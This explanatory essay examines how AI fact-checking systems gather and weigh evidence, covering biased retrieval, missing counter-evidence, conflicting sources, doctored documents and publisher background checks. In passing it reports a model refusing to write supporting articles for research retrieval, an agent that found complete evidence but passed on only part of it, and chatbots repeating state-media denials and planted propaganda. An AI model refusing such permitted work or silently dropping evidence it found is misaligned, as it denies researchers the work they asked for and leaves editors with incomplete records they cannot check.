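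Accuracy was generally highest when the evidence came near the beginning or end of the text, and it tended to fall as the text got longer. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B judged 62% of claims correctly without any evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. When the same evidence was in the middle of the longest text, its accuracy fell to 52%, lower than with no evidence at all. A larger and newer model, Qwen3-32B, never fell below 70% on that dataset, wherever the evidence was.

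The experiment shows that a model can overlook evidence. It doesn't show that the order of the evidence favours one side, because the llama article was unrelated to the claims. A record with eight supporting passages around one opposing passage would test the objection more directly. In the meantime, developers can put the strongest evidence on each side near the top, but someone has to decide which evidence is strongest.

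### The words around a quotation

A justification can imply a verdict even when every citation is sound. "The library *admits* that it opens only 36 hours a week" and "The timetable gives 36 hours a week" cite the same line. So do these two sentences:

- "The hours fell by a quarter, well short of the third that the councillor claimed."
- "The hours fell by a quarter, not far from the third that the councillor mentioned."

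Both sentences would pass a check against the timetables, because neither gets a number wrong. A developer could tell the model to use plain verbs such as "gives" and to avoid words such as "only", but a loaded word is sometimes the accurate one. If the library had denied the cut for months and then confirmed it, "admits" would be fair, and "says" would leave out something the reader should know.

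### What happened when researchers biased the search

HerO, a fact-checking system built from open models, came second in the 2024 AVeriTeC contest. It first has a model write an imaginary fact-check of the claim, then searches for real documents that resemble that fact-check. The model's guess about the answer therefore affects what the system finds.

In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) had a small version of Llama 3.1 write articles about each of 500 claims. Some articles supported the claim, some refuted it and some tried to be balanced. One claim was that Sean Connery had refused, in a letter to Steve Jobs, to appear in an Apple commercial. When told to support this claim, the model cited a 2008 biography of Jobs by Walter Isaacson, whose book came out in 2011. It wrote that Connery had never declined such an offer when told to refute the claim.

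The bias clearly changed the evidence. Of all the documents found by the supporting and refuting searches, only 42% appeared in both. If the two lists were equally long, about 59% of each list also appeared in the other, so the difference is a little smaller than it sounds. The balanced search was closer to the refuting one, with 56% in common.

The pattern of verdicts hardly changed. Compared with ordinary HerO, the supporting version labelled 4 percentage points more claims "supported" and 4 points fewer "refuted". The refuting version didn't change any label's share by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verdict stage is remarkably robust to differences in the evidence. They suggest that it may depend on a few important passages, or that the different documents meant much the same thing.

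This is the best evidence here against the objection, but it is weaker than it looks because the figures are net changes. Ten verdicts that switched from "supported" to "refuted" would cancel out ten that switched the other way. Individual verdicts did change. For a false claim linking the politician Matt Gaetz to a hospice fraud settlement, the supporting version found conflicting evidence, ordinary HerO found too little evidence, and the other two versions correctly returned "refuted".

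Ordinary HerO also labelled two thirds of the claims "refuted" and used the two undecided labels for only 24 of the 500. A system that favours one label so strongly will look stable whatever evidence it is given. Researchers could learn more by counting how many individual verdicts changed and by giving the same sets of evidence to human judges.

### False claims that nothing contradicts

Even a fair search can return one-sided evidence, because sometimes only one side has written anything. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) raised this problem when most systems still relied on finding a passage that contradicted the claim. Its main example was a claim that producing Covid-19 vaccines might mean killing 500,000 sharks. Before fact-checkers looked into it, nobody had a reason to publish that vaccine production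 would not kill sharks.

The fact-checkers instead challenged the reasoning behind the claim, which falsely assumed that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A passage about where squalene comes from seems to support the claim until somebody works out why people believed it.

Glockner and colleagues examined how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims:

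| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the claimant's own source or reasoning | 35 |
| Evidence that contradicted the claim directly | 20 |
| Showing that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

So a system that looked only for direct contradictions could have handled about a quarter of them. Many datasets hid this weakness because their evidence included fact-checks published after the claim. In one large dataset, Glockner and colleagues found signs of this for 69.7% of the false claims.

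They also read the evidence for 100 false claims where their program had detected no such leak. They found passages supporting 40 of the claims, and in 35 of those cases the passages were misinformation too. Only 15 of the 100 claims had opposing evidence that didn't come from a fact-check. Counting passages for and against would therefore have favoured many of the false claims.

Today's systems can search the live web and trace a claim to its source, so they aren't limited to evidence that directly contradicts it. But they still have to use that information correctly. For four claims, the system tested by Pavlíček and colleagues had evidence that the story came from a satirical or fake news site, but it abstained each time because the passages didn't discuss the supposed event itself.

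### Remedies

The obvious remedy is to search separately for evidence on each side, but Bakke and Heggelund found that their model sometimes refused to argue for a claim. It refused at least once for 94 of the 500 claims when they asked for supporting articles, but for only two when they asked for refuting ones. Asked to support the claim that 5G causes Covid-19, it replied, "I can't assist you with that request." A developer could probably avoid many refusals by asking for neutral search terms instead of an argument.

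Telling a model to look for opposing evidence doesn't always help. Xiao and Yu tried this on models that had received a wrong suggestion. Qwen3-Next's rate of opening opposing documents rose by 22.5 points, and its accuracy rose by 23.0 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, though it opened opposing documents barely more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A developer therefore has to test the instruction on the model they plan to use, and measure the accuracy of its answers as well as how often it opens opposing documents.

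A program can check whether both sides appear in the result. *DeepTRACE* (2025) counts an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it has no statements in favour or no statements against. This test would catch the worst cases, but an answer with one weak opposing passage would still pass. For the claim about sharks, the test could push a system to find opposition that doesn't exist.

Publishing the rejected sources along with the search log lets an editor see what the system found and left out. Pavlíček and colleagues had an AI agent search large collections that contained the complete reference evidence for 167 claims. For the real-world claims, they counted cited pages, a looser measure. The agent found the complete evidence for 107 claims but passed it on for only 89. A list of rejected sources could have exposed the omission for the other 18, but it would not have helped with the 60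 claims where the agent never found all the evidence.

Repeated runs can show which verdicts are unstable. When Pavlíček and colleagues had a small model judge 300 claims five times, with the passages in a different order each time, it gave the same verdict all five times on only 200. Some of that disagreement may not be due to order, because in a separate test the same model changed its verdict on 20 of 293 claims when they sent it identical requests twice.

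Varying the search questions may not add much evidence, because rewording a question can't find a document that isn't in the collection. When the same researchers had a model plan several questions and follow-ups, the judge received different material for about four fifths of the claims. Yet compared with a single search, this approach found the complete evidence for only five more claims and lost it for two.

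A second searcher helps most when it has different blind spots from the first, and using a model from another company may not achieve this. Pavlíček and colleagues found that adding an auditor from another model family made the Tribunal's verdicts no more independent, though that experiment involved only judging evidence, not searching for it. They also cite research on 71 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

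Having a person do the second search may not remove the bias. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) warns that the search tools given to human fact-checkers can also be biased. An editor who types the councillor's words into the same search engine may find the same newspaper article at the top of the results. Phoning the library would be a much more independent check.

### Why nobody can count what is missing

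To know how well these remedies work, researchers would have to measure the recall of contrary evidence:

recall = contrary passages found / all contrary passages that exist

(This differs from citation recall, which concerns only the sentences in a justification.) Xiao and Yu could calculate it because they had written every document themselves. On the open web, nobody knows the denominator, which changes every day and includes pages behind paywalls, pages in other languages and records that no search engine has indexed.

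Even a fixed collection can be too big to read in full. *QO-Bench* (2026) reports that checking all 22,984 of its news articles for eight types of event was infeasible, so it used pooling instead. Pooling means judging a selection of candidates and treating the ones that pass as the correct answers. Relevant material outside the pool doesn't count, so a system can miss some of it and still score perfect recall.

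Two searchers can roughly estimate how many contrary passages exist from how much their results overlap. Suppose one finds four and the other finds three, with two in common, so they have found five between them. If they searched independently, there are probably about 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 in total, so one is still missing. But if both use the same search engine and find the same three passages, the formula gives 3 × 3 / 3 = 3. They would conclude that they had found everything, even if there were another 20 that their search engine couldn't reach.

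A newsroom can test a system on claims its staff have already investigated. It could remove the published fact-checks from the search results and count how much of the contrary evidence the staff found also turns up in the system's results. This measures recall only against what the staff found, but a system that misses most of that evidence is not ready to use.

### Does the objection defeat the separation?

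A model that gives verdicts also has to choose evidence, so the objection is not a reason to let the model give the verdict. Readers of its label face the same omissions and also have to rely on the model's judgement of what the evidence shows. Human researchers also choose what to read and quote, so having a person do the search would change the biases without removing them.

But the objection does limit what a system can guarantee. It can guarantee that its quotations are accurate and its searches are disclosed, but not that the evidence is complete or that an editor who reads only the evidence record is making an independent decision. The editor can spot a bad subtraction or a misquoted timetable, but can't tell from the record whether a relevant timetable was left out.

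Separating evidence-gathering from the verdict is therefore most useful when the judge has the means and time to search again. For the library claim, an editor would only need to ask what kind of document would settle the matter, notice that the record has no timetable, and look for one. If nobody will do even that, the newsroom should treat a one-sided record as the model's own verdict and test it as strictly as it would test a label.

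## What happens when the sources themselves are contested?

Suppose the editor notices that the record has no timetable, finds both timetables on the council's website and works out that the library's hours fell by a quarter. The councillor replies that the current timetable is wrong, because the library often closes early and the council doesn't want to admit it. Every quotation in the record is now accurate and nothing obvious is missing, but the two sides still disagree because one doesn't believe the timetable.

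### Kinds of dispute

People dispute sources for different reasons, and a remedy for one dispute may be useless for another.

Sometimes comparable studies disagree. In June 2017, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that Seattle's higher minimum wage had raised pay in restaurants without costing jobs. Days later, a team at the University of Washington found that the city's low-paid workers had lost so many hours that they were earning about $125 a month less on average. The Berkeley team studied only food service, while the Washington team covered many industries but left out businesses with several locations. Both teams could have done honest, careful work and still got different answers.

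An official source may be a party to the dispute. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) reports that a popular chatbot with web search denied war crimes after relying on Syrian state news. State media are a good source for what a government says, but a government accused of war crimes has an obvious reason to deny them.

Other disputes are about definitions. In November 2020 the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions "in previous years". Akhtar and colleagues use this claim to illustrate AVeriTeC's conflicting-evidence verdict. The annotators found that emissions fell by 12%, from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but they also found an estimate that carbon dioxide emissions rose by 3.4% in 2018. These figures can all be right, because even if emissions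 of every greenhouse gas had risen by 3.4% in 2018, the total would still have been 9% lower than in 2007. The disagreement is about which years count and whether a fall followed by a rise is a success.

Some disputes involve values as well as facts. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper about AI and misinformation, discusses the phrase "killer vaccine" and cites European Medicines Agency data showing about one reported death for every 100,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. The vaccines didn't necessarily cause those deaths, so the phrase is misleading. But two people could agree on how many deaths the vaccines caused and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

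Evidence also changes over time. The screenshot that seemed to show no new votes for Spencer Pratt in Los Angeles matched the Associated Press's feed for one minute. Many of the notes correcting the rumour cited the county's results, but a reader who thinks the county is rigging the count will reject those results.

Finally, somebody may have falsified or planted the source. NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that a Moscow-based network called Pravda was publishing pro-Kremlin falsehoods on a huge number of pages, and that ten leading chatbots repeated them about a third of the time.

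A better study might settle the argument about Seattle, and waiting a minute was enough to correct the vote totals. But no document can settle how much risk is acceptable, and if a document comes from an institution the reader rejects, the argument just becomes one about whether to trust the institution.

### Systems rarely recognise conflicting evidence

AVeriTeC's "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking" label covers several of these disputes. Griffith's claim got this label even though no source contradicted another. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether the experts disagree or the politician picked a flattering period, which is a much more serious charge.

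Systems almost never use the label correctly:

| Test | Claims with conflicting evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 contest, described by Akhtar and colleagues | 17 of 1,000 | About 1 for each of the two best systems, 0 for the other five |
| 2026 contest with images, described by Cao and colleagues | 7 of 352 | 2 for the winner, 0 for everyone else |
| Tests by Pavlíček and colleagues, with the evidence supplied | 45 of 300 | 7 for the best single model, 0 or 1 for the larger ones, 0 for the Tribunal |

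The contest scores partly reflect the rules, which gave no credit for a correct label unless the system had also found adequate evidence. The samples are also very small. But even when Pavlíček and colleagues gave the models the annotators' own evidence, the best model still missed 38 of the 45 claims. The Tribunal could return "conflicting" only if its auditor accepted findings on both sides, which happened in 2 of its 958 verdicts.

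People also judged the evidence that systems had retrieved in the 2025 contest. When they thought the evidence was conflicting, the system had answered "refuted" 65% of the time and "conflicting" 6%. These percentages appear to come from 17 cases, but they suggest that systems give a definite verdict even when the evidence they retrieved is conflicting.

The contests give developers little reason to fix this. In 2025, 72% of the claims were false and only 1.7% had conflicting evidence, so a system that never used the "conflicting evidence" label lost almost nothing, and some teams dropped the label. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) describes the same weakness in most of the top systems in the first contest, many of which used much larger models.

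Cao and colleagues point out that even the correct labels depend on the evidence the annotators found. If the annotators had found only the 2007 and 2017 figures, they would probably have labelled Griffith's claim "supported".

### Labelling each passage

A system can also represent disagreement by labelling each passage separately. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) does this in a dataset called DRUID. Warren and colleagues later took all the claims in their experiment, including the windmill claim, from DRUID.

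DRUID has 1,329 claims and 5,490 pairs of a claim and a passage. For each claim, the researchers took the fact-checker's own summary and up to four passages from Google and Bing. Two annotators then decided whether each passage was relevant and which of six stances it took:

- It supports the claim.
- It leans towards supporting it but is insufficient.
- It is insufficient and neutral.
- It is insufficient and contradictory.
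- It leans towards refuting it but is insufficient.
- It refutes the claim.

If one passage supports a claim and another refutes it, a reader can see the disagreement and where it comes from, even if nobody gives the claim an overall label. The two middle stances and the two "leaning" ones also keep a weak passage from counting as much as a decisive one. This matters because half of the passages the search engines found had no clear stance or weren't enough to judge the claim.

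Deciding that two sources conflict is also a judgement, because people often disagree about a passage's stance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the annotators scored 0.71 overall. They scored 0.80 on claims from Factly, an Indian fact-checking site, but only 0.50 on claims from FactCheckNI, which covers Northern Ireland.

### Showing which passages clash

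A model given conflicting passages may become less certain, but a score such as 65% doesn't explain why. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, raises the same objection to phrases such as "I am not sure, but". It also summarises CLUE, a method that Sun, Warren and colleagues designed to point to the conflicting passages (*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, 2025).

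CLUE has three steps. First, it measures how uncertain the model is about the verdict:

uncertainty = −Σ P(label) × log P(label)

The sum covers three labels, "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". If the model gives them probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, its uncertainty is 0.39. If it gives them 45%, 45% and 10%, its uncertainty is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.10.

Second, CLUE searches the model's internal computations for pairs of phrases that the model connected while reaching its answer. The two phrases can come from the claim and a passage, or from two different passages. A second model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Third, CLUE gives the three most important pairs to the first model and prompts it to explain how they affected its certainty. For the library claim, the model might write that the councillor's "a third" conflicts with the timetable's 36 hours,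 and that the newspaper article agrees with the councillor.

To test whether such explanations were faithful, the researchers inserted a word into the claim or evidence and measured how much the model's uncertainty changed. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention the word when the change was large. With ordinary prompting, the correlation was between −0.03 and −0.13, so explanations were slightly less likely to mention the words that had a larger effect. The best version of CLUE raised the correlation to 0.10, which is still weak on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The explanations also mentioned at most 44% of the phrase pairs that CLUE had selected.

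Raters found CLUE's explanations more helpful and informative than those from ordinary prompting. But in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who read explanations based on CLUE accepted wrong advice about as often as the other groups did, even though the researchers had edited some of the explanations to make the conflict in the evidence and its effect explicit.

CLUE needs access to a model's internal calculations, so a newsroom can't use it on a closed commercial model. It also explains the model's uncertainty, which may not match the state of the evidence. For example, five copies of one report could make a model more confident than the evidence warrants. After CLUE finds a conflict between passages, someone still has to decide which one to believe.

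### When somebody has altered the documents

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, from November 2026, tests what happens when the documents are damaged or false. It uses 190 claims each in English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checker's article without the sentences that gave away the verdict. A program then damaged these articles by deleting random sentences, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, replacing sentences with unrelated ones, or changing important details in the sentences most similar to the claim.

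Changing details in the articles lowered accuracy the most. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 80.00% of the claims right with the original English articles, but only 22.11% after lighter changes to details and 16.84% after heavier ones. Deleting relevant sentences did much less harm, and the lighter deletions left accuracy at 55.79%. In German, replacing sentences with unrelated ones lowered accuracy only from 70.53% to 66.84%, while lighter changes to details lowered it to 30.53%.

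Language made a large difference even when the evidence was intact. Llama scored 24.74% in Greek and 17.89% in Romanian. Machine-translating the claims into English raised these scores to 64.21% and 50.53%. Qwen 2.5 7B, another small model, scored higher than Llama in both languages but gained less from translation.

These figures need careful reading because most of the claims were false and the study counted only "refuted" as correct. If a program changes the sentence that refutes a claim, the article may no longer refute it. A model that then changes its answer is following its evidence, which Deng and colleagues reward in their deletion tests. "Not enough evidence" may also be the right answer once the relevant sentences are gone.

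Two larger models in the study also marked the quality of Llama's reasoning. With the heavier edits, one model's marks for English fell only from 19 to 15.5 out of 25. The study suggests that automatic marking underestimates the damage. Another explanation is that the markers assessed only how well Llama used the evidence it had, and a model can reason well from a doctored page.

A quotation check wouldn't detect a doctored page, since an exact quotation from the page would still match it. To catch the change, someone has to compare the page with an archived copy, the original record or an independent account.

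### Judging a source takes another source

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler case, a search for the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from international football because of President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The search returned a story from Mehr, an Iranian news agency, that supported the claim and a BBC story that contradicted it.

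Most British readers would believe the BBC. If asked why, they could point out that Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run American website that reviews publishers, rates Mehr as untrustworthy. They would then have to explain why anyone should trust Media Bias/Fact Check. They could cite someone who has reviewed its work, but the same question would arise about that reviewer.

Schlichtkrull describes this regress as "turtles all the way down" and concedes that checking a publisher can establish trust only for people who already trust some sources. Suppose, for example, that two readers initially think the claim about Pogba is as likely to be true as false. Each believes that one outlet is right about such claims 95% of the time and the other 60%, but they disagree about which outlet is more reliable. For the reader who trusts the BBC more, the odds that Pogba retired are (60/40) × (5/95),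 or about 0.08 to 1.

| What the readers have seen | Prefers the BBC | Prefers Mehr |
|---|---|---|
| Both reports | 7% likely that he retired | 93% likely |
| Both reports and Pogba's own denial | 0.1% likely | 11% likely |

With only the two reports, the readers draw opposite conclusions from the same record. The second row adds that Pogba publicly called the story fake news, on the assumption that both readers think a player's statements about his own plans are right 99% of the time. Both readers then reach the same conclusion, although one still has some doubt.

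So a regress can stop at any source that both sides accept, even if for different reasons. This fails when they share no such source, as when a reader thinks that the council, the newspaper and the library are all lying about the library's hours.

### Background checks on publishers

Schlichtkrull addresses this problem with a "media background check", a short account of a publisher's ownership, funding, political leanings, and past corrections or failed fact-checks. He collected 6,709 such checks from Media Bias/Fact Check and had models write their own using Google search.

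To test whether the models' checks were useful, he asked 11 researchers to answer questions using two web pages that disagreed. They rated the difficulty of deciding which page to trust, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), at 1.95 with background checks and 2.88 without. The researchers also compared answers that GPT-4 had written from a single page. They preferred the answer informed by a background check in 165 of 220 comparisons and the other answer in 26, and they found the answers informed by checks less misleading. But the experiment didn't measure whether the researchers' own answers were correct. The researchers also study automated fact-checking and similar problems, so they may use such checks better than most readers would.

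The models' checks also omitted a lot. GPT-3.5 with Google reproduced only 26.1% of the facts that Schlichtkrull extracted from Media Bias/Fact Check's reports, and contradicted 6.3%. Newer models have not done much better. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) tested eight models on 200 publishers, and the best reproduced 29.9% of the facts. GPT-5 mini reproduced 27.8% but contradicted only 5.5%, fewer than most of the others.

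The scores make the checks look worse than they are. A model gets no credit for a true and useful fact that the volunteers left out. When Schlichtkrull scored the volunteers' reports against themselves, they got only 84.1%. Both studies also kept the volunteers' website out of the search results, although a real system could use it.

A more basic problem is that both studies use one volunteer website as the standard. The volunteers' report on Natural News, a site known for health misinformation, lists online advertising as the site's source of income, while GPT-3.5's background check lists sales of supplements and other products. Either account could be incomplete, so a reader who wants to know how the site makes money would have to verify the background check.

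The website also doesn't cover every source. It had reports on 29 of the 40 sources in Schlichtkrull's experiments, and he considered 9 of those reports incomplete. Hagström and colleagues couldn't assess 26% of the passages in DRUID using its lists. A missing report isn't evidence that a source is bad, but a poorly designed system could treat it that way, which would penalise small and foreign publishers.

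### Filter the sources or describe them?

A system that has a background check on its sources can hide the weak ones, move them down the list or describe them. Ge and colleagues compared these options on 611 claims for which Google had returned pages on both sides, according to GPT-4. Fact-checkers had already rated every claim clearly true or false, so even settled questions can produce conflicting search results. The 611 were about a fifth of the claims the researchers searched for.

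The table shows how often three open models judged the claims correctly when Ge and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check:

| How the system used the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Removed sources with low ratings | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Ranked credible sources higher | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Described each source to the model | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

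Removing sources made almost no difference. Ranking by credibility made the answers worse, probably because a respected publisher may have published nothing useful about the claim. Ge and colleagues add that a single score loses information. According to Schlichtkrull, a publisher may be dependable in general but unreliable about health care, or about one of its advertisers. Describing the sources avoids both problems and helped all three models slightly.

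The gains are less impressive than they look. Four fifths of the claims were false, so a program that answered "no" every time would have scored 79.5%, higher than nearly every result in the table. Describing the sources still raised Llama's and Mistral's scores by about two points on a measure that gives equal weight to true and false claims.

People had trouble too. Ge and colleagues asked four language researchers to judge claims with conflicting evidence, and the four got about half right. Ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check raised their accuracy from 49.5% to 50.3%, and adding background checks written by a model lowered it to 48.5%. With so few people, these differences mean little, but the study gives no reason to think that a background check enables a confused reader to judge such claims well.

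### Criteria and conditions

If a newsroom publishes its criteria for a reliable source, people can at least see and challenge its judgement. It could state that it prefers original records to reports about them, discloses financial interests, and doesn't count a government's denial as independent evidence about its own conduct. If it then treated the council's timetable as decisive, the councillor could object that the timetable is also the council's evidence about its own conduct. The newsroom would have to show why the timetable was different, or send somebody to the library at closing time to check.

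Publishing criteria for judging sources doesn't settle the dispute, because someone can reject the criteria. Applying them also takes judgment. To decide whether a source "has a good record of accuracy", for example, someone has to choose which errors count and how far back to look.

Another option is to state a conclusion conditionally: "If the library keeps to its published timetable, its hours have fallen by a quarter since 2020." The councillor can accept this sentence and still insist that the library closes early, so both sides can see that they disagree about whether the library keeps to its timetable. Conclusions drawn from the Seattle studies would also need conditions, such as which workers and businesses each study covered.

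However, a condition can mislead by making a plain fact sound doubtful, as in "If official records are accurate, Paris is in France." A system should use a condition only when it can name a specific reason for doubt, and it should give that reason. The councillor's report of early closing is specific and easy to check, unlike a general suspicion that councils lie.

### Can anyone check a disputed fact?

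In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argued that fact-checkers treat facts as unambiguous, as if there could be no genuine political debate about them, and so are bound to mistake disagreement for lying. They objected to practices such as rating predictions and giving a single rating to a statement that contains several facts.

Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015). She agreed that fact-checkers should meet high standards but thought Uscinski and Butler were wrong to dismiss the whole practice. She pointed out that different fact-checking organisations largely agreed when they judged the same political claims, which would be surprising if their verdicts were arbitrary.

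Agreement among fact-checkers is good evidence that their verdicts aren't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are accurate. Fact-checkers consult the same records, read one another's work and have similar training, so they could share a mistake or a political assumption. But Uscinski and Butler's criticism is weak when applied to a claim like the councillor's, where the main step is a subtraction. It is much stronger when applied to a claim that Seattle's minimum wage hurt the poor, which combines a question about causes with a decision about who counts as poor and what counts as harm.

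An evidence record addresses one of their complaints by splitting a claim into separate questions. It can also label a prediction as a prediction. But it can't make an ambiguous question precise unless someone chooses a meaning, and that person may favour one side.

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* makes a more general argument against relying on AI to identify misinformation. The designers can't know that a flagged statement really is misinformation unless they know that the process that flagged it is reliable, and they can't know that the process is reliable unless they know that the statements it flags really are misinformation. Their reasoning is circular unless they can establish one of the two independently.

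The paper finds problems with every version of the obvious solution, which is to rely on expert consensus. Unanimous agreement is rare, and experts who privately disagree may accept a joint statement for practical reasons. A majority can exclude good work by the minority. Some scientific facts, such as that the Sun is a star, will almost certainly never change, but political arguments are seldom about them.

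The argument shows that designers can't prove a system reliable from nothing. They can still measure how often it is right on claims whose answers both sides accept, such as election dates and published vote totals, but success on these easy claims may not carry over to disputed ones. The paper itself allows for confidence about obvious cases, as it must, since it calls "killer vaccine" misinformation.

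The paper mainly criticizes AI that deletes posts or makes them harder to find. It favors instead a network of journalists, campaigners, bloggers and other people who pass on expert knowledge and challenge one another. It distinguishes experts' trust in one another's work from the public's trust in experts, and argues that people who understand an audience are better at earning the public's trust. A regulator's data may satisfy other scientists but mean nothing to a parent who can't assess them. A local doctor could explain the data and answer the parent's questions.

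That fits well with a system that supplies evidence and leaves the verdict to others. But the paper gives little evidence for its assumption that specialisation produces good intermediaries. Intermediaries can also compete to tell people what they want to hear. The Los Angeles notes show that open dispute among people who distrust each other can keep accurate corrections from appearing.

### Two ways to get the Pogba claim wrong

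To avoid taking sides, a system might write, "Mehr reported that Pogba had quit the French team over Macron's comments, but the BBC reported that he had not." Both halves are accurate, but together they create a false balance. A reader would think the matter was open, even though Pogba himself had denied the story.

To avoid false balance, a system might remove the Mehr story because of its low rating and write, "Pogba has not retired from international football." This is true, but it hides a judgment about credibility. Someone who had read the Mehr story that morning couldn't tell whether the system had missed it or rejected it. If Mehr had been right this time, an editor reading the record would have had no way to notice. Verbs can also imply a judgment without stating it, as in "the BBC confirmed" and "Mehr alleged".

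A better version would be: "Mehr reported that Pogba had quit the French team. Pogba publicly denied this, and he later played for France again." This includes Mehr's report and shows why the evidence points against it. The reader doesn't have to accept anyone's rating of Mehr or the BBC, because Pogba's denial and the team sheets are better evidence than either outlet's reputation.

The system couldn't have written this on the morning the story appeared, because Pogba might not have replied yet and certainly hadn't played another match. An accurate record at that point would have listed the outlets carrying the story and noted that neither Pogba nor the French federation had commented. It would also have needed a date, so that anyone reading it a week later would know it might be out of date.

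The approach works because the claim was about one man's decision and he was free to speak. The people who know most about the war crimes the chatbot denied may be dead, in hiding or working for the accused government. A record can still show who made each statement, what they could have seen and what they stood to gain. It can also show whether a photograph predates the supposed event, or whether the government changed its story. If the remaining evidence depends on whether a witness is honest, the system should give the reasons for and against believing that witness and leave the decision to someone who can defend it.

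Evidence is available for assessing the phrase "killer vaccine", but it doesn't establish how small a risk has to be before a vaccine counts as safe. A record can include the European Medicines Agency's figure, with a note that it counts reported deaths after vaccination whatever their cause, alongside the risk of dying from Covid-19 without the vaccine. A reader who distrusts the agency can look for the same pattern in another country's data.
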